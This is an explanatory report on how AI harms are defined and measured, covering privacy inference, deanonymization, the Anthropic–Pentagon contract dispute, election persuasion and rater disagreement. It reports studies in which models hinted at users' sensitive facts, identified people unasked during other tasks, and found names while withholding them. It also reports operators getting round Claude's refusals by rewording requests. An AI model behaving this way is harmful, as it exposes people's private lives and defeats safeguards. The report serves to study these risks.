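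An assistant can also reveal private information about its own user. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models invented memories of a user, including records that suggested a religion or a medical condition such as diabetes. The models then answered routine requests, such as a work colleague's question about hotel bookings. In one example, the assistant never mentioned diabetes but asked for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. A second model, playing the recipient, read each reply and guessed what it revealed.

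When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but the recipient could still infer it in 25%, 16% and 16% of cases respectively. The recipient had three guesses, and a case counted if any of five replies gave the fact away, so a single email would be less revealing. The researchers subtracted the guesses that succeeded without any sensitive records. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the word "diabetes" would have passed nearly all of these replies, although they let an employer infer what the user had shared only with the assistant.

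### Naming anonymous people

Researchers could identify people from supposedly anonymous data long before language models existed. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth were enough to identify 87% of Americans. In 2006, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few film ratings could identify customers in a dataset that Netflix had released. These attacks required structured data and a skilled analyst, which protected most people who posted under a false name.

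*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection has largely gone. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. The agent named 226 correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The success rate would be lower against careful users, because people who link their real profile to an account are not trying hard to hide. The researchers argue that the low rate of wrong answers is more likely to hold for careful users, because a well-calibrated attacker can decline to guess.

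In a larger test, reported in October in *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews about using AI at work. They based each interview on a real person who had identified themselves publicly on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The best five of 15 set-ups named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models named between 15% and 28% without searching the web, so information learned in training also helps models identify people.

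The same researchers tried to identify the people in 1,250 real anonymised interviews that Anthropic had released, and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). That is a minimum, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the remaining names. The result still suggests that most people with an ordinary online presence are much harder to find than the subjects of the main test.

The usual safeguards gave only partial protection. Wen and Li took a sample of transcripts from which models had already identified the person and masked names of places, organisations and the like. At least one model still identified 85% of the people. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had found it during its search. Although the user doesn't see the name, it may remain in the records of the search provider or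 of the company running the agent.

AI models sometimes identify people without being asked to. In a controlled test in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026), Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to a named individual in 16 of 20 cases while doing an analysis that didn't call for identifying anyone. An instruction to protect privacy reduced this, but the model then did the legitimate task less well.

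### Harmless facts that add up to a life

Weak clues can identify a person when they are combined. Suppose an anonymous writer mentions that she lives in an American town of 20,000, works as a nurse and has her birthday on 3 March. About one American in 100 is a nurse, so the town has around 200. With 365 possible birthdays, she is more likely than not to be the only one with that birthday. None of the three facts is private, and she may have posted them years apart.

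Facts that are harmless one by one can reveal a great deal when someone combines them, which is known as the *aggregation problem*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Profiling for Pennies*, with the consent of 30 computer scientists. Their agent started with a name and an employer and used what it found in each search to choose the next. Each profile cost less than $3. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected an average of 96 facts per person, and 93% of them were true. Human experts took about as long and found 15, all correct. The Gemini result is close to a worst case for privacy, because two of the four models tested were right less than 80% of the time and academics leave unusually long public trails.

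Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people to rate such intrusions. Participants considered a combined profile worse than a single inferred fact, but they disagreed sharply about whether looking up public information invaded privacy at all. A rule about "private data" would not cover a profile made only of public facts, and a rule against researching people would stop a tenant from checking a landlord.

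The problem is especially hard for filters, which usually judge one request at a time. A man looking for his former wife might ask a chatbot which school uses a certain crest, when its day ends, and which nearby streets have parking. Any parent might ask the same questions, but together the answers tell him where she will be when school ends. A company could look for the pattern across a conversation, but he could split the questions between accounts or rival chatbots. Similarly, Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably block re-identification, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which people also do for many innocent purposes.

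American courts have faced the same difficulty with location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant based on probable cause. The records placed his phone near four robberies, according to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States*. Anyone on the street could have seen him on any of those days, but the Supreme Court held that collecting the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, partly because together they formed an "all-encompassing record of the holder's whereabouts", in a passage the law firm ZwillGen quotes.

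On 29 June 2026 the court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had asked Google which phones were near a bank robbery, and ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) explains that obtaining two hours of data was enough to count as a search. So, at least for phone locations, a search no longer requires a long record. But in both cases the government had demanded the data from a company. The court did not decide whether the protection applies when an agency buys similar records from a data broker, and the *Carpenter* majority expressly declined to address collection for national security. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about these open questions.

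### The Pentagon's contract terms

Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the US Defense Department excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree, and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency production powers to force it to comply.

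The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in either of the things Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier deciding the matter. Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and voters can replace the people who command them, but nobody elected Anthropic. Another worry was practical: if a commander and a company read an exclusion differently during an operation, the company might get to decide because it controls the software.

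Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not rule out the surveillance that worried him. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that they might one day be necessary for defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person.

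On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a label normally applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. The agreement allowed any lawful use but prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing laws and orders. Critics replied that monitoring under a permissive law would count as constrained. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new wording that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. The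 revision directly addressed Amodei's example, so the department apparently would accept some written limit on purchased data, though from a different company and in different words.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two places because the department's two designations rested on separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington.

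On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the first designation. Her order restored the situation as it was before 27 February and let officials take any lawful action they could have taken then, according to a passage quoted by WFMD, a radio station. On 8 April, the Washington court declined to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk reported that its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a conflict. They still expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, and agreed to hear the case quickly.

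At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with a model can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Lin reached a similar view in her final ruling in late August, calling Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Joel Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, disagreed with the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thought that Lin had underrated the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A week after the ruling, a senior Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still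 a designated risk.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

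Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's exclusions were wise, but Katsas's reasoning matters to any developer choosing how to enforce a red line. Training a model to refuse is more dependable than a contract clause, particularly on classified systems where the developer can't see what users do. Such training also gives a government reason to fear that the model will fail to carry out a lawful order.

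### The words nobody defined

Suppose an agency buys location records for 50 million phones and asks a model to list everyone who visited both a naval base and a foreign consulate. The agency is looking for spies and will read only the 40 names the model returns. Anthropic's exclusion covers only "mass" surveillance, and the company did not say how many people that means. Lawyers could disagree about whether to count the 50 million people whose records the model searched or only the 40 whom an official investigated. Whether the search meets the department's standard, "lawful", depends on a question about purchased data that the Supreme Court has not answered.

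OpenAI's revised clause mentions purchased data but adds the word "intentionally". If the agency targets foreign agents and monitors Americans in the process, it could say that it did so unintentionally. All three formulas also protect mainly people in the United States, so a model could monitor the population of another country without breaching any of them.

The weapons clause has similar gaps. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the decision entirely. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, and it is debatable whether that officer is still making the decision. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but gives "appropriate" no fixed meaning. OpenAI's contract ties its limit to whatever human control the law or department policy requires, so the department could loosen the limit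 by rewriting its own policy.

### What usage policies forbid

Companies' everyday rules on surveillance appear in their usage policies, not in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The table compares the main prohibitions in three published versions.

| Policy | Tracking | Faces and other biometric data | Profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent | Sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion | Scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent |
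| OpenAI, October 2025 | Identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement | Building face recognition databases without consent | Social scoring, and profiling people to infer sensitive traits |
| Google, December 2024 | Tracking or monitoring people without consent | Using biometric data without legally required consent | Using personal data without legally required consent |

OpenAI's list is fairly specific because it closely resembles Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Google's rules on data depend on local law, so they protect people least where the law is weakest, but its rule on tracking does not depend on local law. The three policies are clearer about surveillance than about identifying anonymous people. A request to name the author of an anonymous post would probably fall under more general language on privacy.

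Consent is a convenient but unreliable test, because it can rule out justified intrusions and allow ones that people were pressured to accept. A mountain rescue team can't ask an unconscious hiker for permission to trace her phone. Strictly requiring consent would also forbid a good deal of ordinary journalism, since few people agree to have a stranger compile their public posts. And an employee who must accept monitoring software to keep his job has consented on paper, but not freely.

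Governments can also negotiate different terms. Since 2024, Anthropic has allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, which its public policy otherwise restricts, but it has kept its ban on domestic surveillance. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a published policy what a particular government customer may do. In this case, the public found out because the negotiations broke down.

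## What counts as harm to democratic processes?

People use "election interference" for at least five things that AI can do. It can give voters a false election date or polling place, fake a recording of a candidate, run a network of accounts posing as citizens, tailor political arguments to individuals, or slant its answers to political questions. Agreement that these are harmful weakens roughly in that order. Almost nobody defends lying about when an election takes place, but people with opposing views can't agree on what an unbiased answer to a political question would look like.

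### From false polling dates to invented citizens

A text message telling one party's supporters to vote on Wednesday, when the election is on Tuesday, is false by anyone's standard and can make them miss the election. Objections arise because company rules cover more than election dates. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), nobody may use its Claude models to spread misleading information about voting processes. Many Republicans would protest if Anthropic applied that rule to the claim that postal ballots invite fraud. They see the claim as a fair warning, while many Democrats see it as a way to keep people from voting.

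OpenAI forbids "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that when a user requests a picture that may discourage voting, ChatGPT now produces a cartoon-like drawing instead of a realistic image. A user can still illustrate a complaint about six-hour queues, but people are unlikely to mistake the drawing for a news photograph.

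Large majorities of both American parties want to ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements, so the dispute is mostly about satire. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after challenges from the conservative satire site The Babylon Bee and Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. OpenAI supports a federal bill against knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI content about federal candidates, which would also require somebody to decide when a joke becomes deceptive. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the bill doesn't appear to place any burden on the companies whose models make the fakes.

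Few people in either party would defend a foreign government that poses as thousands of local voters. The parties disagree more about domestic networks. Conservatives who suspect that "disinformation" is an excuse for censorship would want proof that the accounts are fake, not just that the opinions are wrong. A rule about who is speaking is easier to defend than one about what they say, but it still has hard cases. The three men who wrote the *Federalist Papers* all signed themselves "Publius", and hardly anyone calls that manipulation. An activist who runs ten accounts that agree with one another is doing something different, because readers think they are seeing ten people.

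### What companies have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several covert political operations that relied on Claude. The most elaborate was a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. Its operators ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. They used census and electoral records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and looked for divisions over race, religion and royalty. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread into genuine communities.

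In Moldova, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles for Russian media. The same person spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic found one published post that matched Claude's text exactly, with about 2,000 views. This was a small part of a larger effort, in which a Russian-funded network offered people money to attack the governing party online. An undercover BBC reporter who joined the network found that its trainers recommended ChatGPT. The party kept its majority, though the campaign may have changed some votes.

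In the Bangladeshi case, a single person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and generated at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. The stories were meant for rural viewers with limited literacy. Matching videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no sign of a wider audience.

None of these investigations measured what voters believed or how they voted. View counts are a poor substitute, especially when the operators are faking views. AI's contribution is also hard to isolate because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes, such groups typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. A company can see only the misuse of its own products, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

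It is too early to judge AI's role in the US midterms of November 2026. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) warned that the most important uses might not come to light until 2027 or later. In 2016 the Trump campaign appeared to neglect data, and the public learned only afterwards how heavily it had relied on digital advertising and voters' social media data.

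### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can directly measure whether people changed their minds, which investigators of real operations rarely learn. *Science* and *Nature* each published a large set of such experiments in December 2025.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each chatted with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for it. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would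 move it by 15.9.

Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be persuasive. Giving it information about the person added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These findings make it harder to defend treating personalised persuasion as the harm, since personalisation seems to add little.

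In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to a model changed people's support for candidates. They randomly assigned people to a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates in the American election of 2024 or the Canadian or Polish election of 2025. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. After about six minutes, the model supporting Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about ten points. These are points on a scale of preference, not shares of the vote, so a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

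Neither paper compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, could conclude only that AI-generated content can match human-written content in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since tested AI against skilled persuaders, with 18,978 conversations in four experiments. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

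The models' advantage came from speed and length. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

### From a survey to a polling station

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and stayed for a conversation that most voters would never start. In the *Nature* experiments they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might not carry over to real politics. The 2026 experiments partly address this concern because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but the participants were still paid volunteers.

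Most of the persuasive effect also fades. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained after more than a month in Lin and colleagues' experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than one held months earlier. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

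The number of people a campaign can reach may matter more than how persuasive its chatbot is. If one voter in 50 talked to a campaign's chatbot, and every 100 conversations switched three votes, the campaign would switch six votes in every 10,000. Each switch takes a vote from the opponent and gives it to the candidate, so this could overturn a lead of just under 12 votes in 10,000. Some elections are that close, but most aren't, and the opposing campaign can also build a chatbot.

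The experiments show that AI can change political opinions when people listen to it, and the threat reports show that people are trying to use it in politics. But no published study appears to have measured how a covert AI campaign affects votes.

### Is it harmful to win an argument?

If a chatbot gives a voter true and relevant facts about a housing policy and she changes her mind, it is hard to identify anyone who was harmed. Teachers, newspapers and candidates persuade people the same way, and a democracy depends on it. A rule against all persuasion would also protect whatever people already believe. An underfunded challenger might reasonably complain that it favours incumbents, who already have staff and airtime.

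If a company counted only false claims as harm, it could remove every false statement and still have a product that changes a great many minds. The *Science* experiments give some support to this narrow definition, because about 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average set-up. But the number of claims mattered most, and falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became less accurate without becoming significantly more persuasive.

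Participants in the 2026 experiments could not filter out the falsehoods either. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. So the accuracy of political persuasion depends largely on whoever builds and instructs the model. This finding also weakens the usual defence of free argument, that listeners will sort good claims from bad, at least when they hear dozens of claims at once.

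A model can also mislead with true statements, for example by describing every scandal in one party and none in the other. And the party with the better model, or the company that decides which causes its model will argue for, gains influence unrelated to the strength of its case. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this worry, but they also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Selective and unequal persuasion existed long before AI, and a company can't easily turn objections to them into a rule for which conversations an employee should stop.

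### Slanted answers

Bias is harder still, because critics on each side see it in answers that the other side thinks fair. The American right complains of it most loudly, and President Trump's order against "woke AI" made avoiding it a condition for selling to the government. But Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two December papers, warned that chatbots' facts are less reliable when they argue for right-wing positions. Some conservatives would answer that the fact-checkers are biased, so the disagreement would continue.

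Companies have responded by measuring balance instead of truth. Anthropic gives its models prompts from across the political spectrum and marks a model down if, for example, it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for its opposite. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. This definition is precise enough to test, but many people would say that some positions deserve only one sentence, and they disagree about which ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also count refusing to discuss politics as a sign of bias. Bernard doubts that this is obvious unless one already regards silence as censorship.

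*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they believed it was politically biased. That effect might limit the damage from a slanted model, but a politician who falsely accuses a fair model of bias can also use it to make voters ignore accurate information.

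### Different rules for the same campaign

Bernard compared what the companies had published by June 2026. The table also includes OpenAI's October update.

| Company | Campaign messages | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and no political advertisements | No election interference, discouraging people from voting or deceiving them about where AI content came from |
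| Anthropic | Allowed if they are not deceptive | No deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics or misleading voting information |
| Google | No specific limit in its election statement | Rules against deceptive advertisements and manipulated media, but none described for what its Gemini chatbot may create |
| Meta | No specific limit for its AI models in its election statement | The terms for its Llama models forbid disinformation |
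| xAI | No clear election policy | No clear election policy |

A campaign volunteer who generated 500 truthful text messages, each adapted to a different neighbourhood, would break OpenAI's rules but probably not Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids such messages even if a person reviews each one before sending it. It also bars campaigns from building chatbots that talk to voters, which the experiments suggest is the most effective use. The reason OpenAI gives is that the public needs more time to adapt to AI, not that the messages are harmful in themselves.

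OpenAI lets a campaign use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a candidate will deliver, but it doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled". A village council candidate who asks for one leaflet and prints 200 copies could argue that she asked for a single piece of writing. Anthropic avoids that question, but its moderators have to decide what is deceptive, which is often what the parties are arguing about. xAI's Grok will endorse candidates, according to a newspaper report that Bernard cites. This doesn't break a promise of neutrality, because xAI has no election policy.

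### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

OpenAI tried to define dangerous persuasion in advance in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023), which graded each model's persuasiveness on four levels. At the highest level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework and chose to address it through other rules and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk.

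Harmful manipulation came back as a category through the EU's code of practice, whose signatories have to assess it. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions only the distortion of behaviour. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It does not yet estimate how likely or severe the risk from manipulation is.

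Google DeepMind set a threshold in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold defines the harm in advance, but it doesn't specify whether a "substantial" change is four points or 40.

Much of the evidence supports OpenAI's view that monitoring a product in use suits many of these risks better than testing the model before release. A paragraph praising a prime minister is harmless in a speech but deceptive when posted from a thousand fake citizens' accounts, and testers can't distinguish these uses by examining the model alone. A persuasion threshold would also be hard to set. If the limit were "better than expert humans", the models in the 2026 experiments, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, would already have crossed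 it, yet the companies had released them and nobody has traced a stolen election to them.

Critics reply that OpenAI has given up deciding what would be too dangerous to release. Zvi Mowshowitz called its reasons for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive", and cited a response from OpenAI's own o3 model that described them as "strategically unconvincing". The criticism is fair about what models can do but less fair about how people use them, because OpenAI's campaign rules give investigators the definition they need to decide which accounts to ban. Those rules take effect only after a model is on sale, however, so OpenAI can't use them to decide when to withhold one.

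Companies can run some useful tests before release. Anthropic ran simulated conversations in which a user tries, step by step, to set up an influence operation, and its models responded appropriately in 90% to 94% of cases. Before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it also tested whether models could plan and run a whole campaign without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks without them. These tests are weak evidence of how many voters a campaign would persuade, but they show how much labour a model could save a propagandist. Refusals don't always stop an operation. When Claude refused some of the Malaysian operators' requests, they negotiated milder wording and continued building.

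Monitoring can detect an operation aimed at an election too late to protect the vote. Anthropic's report covers accounts the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so it acted against the Moldovan operation at least two months after Moldovans had voted. Companies also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop and had a second model choose the most persuasive of its possible replies. The small model became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so these conversations still passed through a company's systems. A propagandist could avoid this by using an open-weight model for that job too, although the researchers did not test how well that would work.

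## Why do people applying the same definition disagree?

Moderators or an automated classifier have to apply a company's definition, often to messages the company did not anticipate. Two moderators applying the same definition to the same message can reach opposite decisions. One may have made a mistake, they may have read an unclear sentence in the definition differently, or they may disagree about what is harmful.

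### From "serious harm" to a decision

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that AI developers borrow a method from social scientists, who have long had to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. The method separates four things: the broad idea with all its meanings, a written definition that selects some of those meanings, the instruments people use to apply the definition, such as instructions for raters or a classifier, and the results those instruments produce.

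Suppose a company wants its chatbot to avoid "serious harm". People use the phrase for a broken leg, a lost pension or a ruined reputation. The policy team defines it as "lasting physical, psychological or financial injury to a person", which leaves out damage to institutions. A colleague then writes instructions with nine examples of physical injury and one of fraud, so raters learn to look mainly for physical danger. One rater reads a reply that tells a widower to put all his savings into one cryptocurrency. The definition arguably covers this reply, but she lets it through because it resembles none of the examples and is her 400th of the day.

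A manager who sees only a rater's decision can't tell whether an error came from the definition, the instructions or fatigue, and each needs a different remedy. Wallach and colleagues give an example from their own work on text that demeans social groups. One way to measure such text is to count particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. One such list left out calling disabled people "inspirational". A rater who followed the instructions perfectly would still have missed it, so hiring more raters would not have helped.

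AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to a test without writing a definition. Two widely used tests for stereotypes relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

### Why 96% agreement can mean little

Companies often check a definition by giving two raters the same outputs and counting how often they agree. Suppose each rater reads 1,000 outputs and flags 50 as harmful, and both flag 30 of the same ones.

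| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 30 | 20 |
| Rater A passes | 20 | 930 |

The two raters agree on 960 of the 1,000 outputs, or 96%. But a rater who flagged nothing would agree with either of them 95% of the time, because most outputs are harmless.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If each rater flagged 5% of outputs at random, both would flag the same output 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). They would therefore agree on 90.5% of outputs by luck. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most they could have achieved above it:

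κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But the simplest figure may be the most useful to a company. The raters agreed on only 30 (43%) of the 70 outputs that at least one of them flagged.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa also appears in real tests. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge and human experts assessed 100 simulated counselling conversations for harm. They agreed in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. A high kappa doesn't prove accuracy either, since two raters who misread an instruction in the same way would score 1.

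### How much raters disagree

*DICES Dataset*, by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), was an early large study of disagreement about AI safety. They recruited 123 Americans to judge a chatbot's last reply in 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke it. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104 judgements of every conversation, whereas most such projects collect three to five. About 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that agreement was only 0.24 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for many raters.

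The company's safety experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In most of these, the expert considered the reply unsafe and the majority did not. But the questionnaire was broad. A reply counted as unsafe if the answer to any question was "yes", and the questions covered product endorsements and political views as well as serious dangers.

In a successor study from Google DeepMind, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 of them judged each of 1,000 AI-generated images together with its prompt. Agreement was again 0.24, but it would probably be higher for ordinary images, because the researchers chose these images for the disagreement they had caused among earlier raters.

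Raters' backgrounds made a small difference. When a woman and a man rated how harmful they personally found the same image, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater. These chances fell to 52% and 53% when raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, focusing on borderline requests. One disputed prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. The content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in scores. Raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% counting combinations of traits as well. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher scores, while men,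 liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

A company can avoid ignoring a group's view by recruiting a balanced panel, but this is unlikely to remove disagreement because people within each group also differ. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which individuals' moral values and rating habits predicted their safety judgements better than broad demographic categories.

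### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

To find out why the DICES raters disagreed, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues built a simple statistical model of each rater's decisions and compared it with a model of the experts' decisions (*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, 2026).

Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better training could correct this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging an offensive remark. The instructions didn't explain whether changing the subject was good enough, so the company needed to clarify them.

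In other cases the raters seemed to have different values. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot talked warmly about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials as a group judged this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Training raters can't resolve that difference, so someone has to decide how much a chatbot should do to correct false beliefs. Such splits are usually settled by majority vote, which hides the kind of disagreement behind them.

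Unclear rules and clashes of values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule can mean taking a side. A company does this if it adds a sentence requiring chatbots to contradict false claims. A company may not always need one answer for everyone. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) asks raters in places including India, Korea and Singapore to judge replies by local law and social norms, so raters in two countries can give opposite answers and both be right.

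### AI models as judges

Companies increasingly use AI models to judge other models' outputs, because a model can review thousands of replies without fatigue. But models often disagree even when they apply the same definition. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 replies complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the replies, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found them in about 36%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies, and kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.42 across all three.

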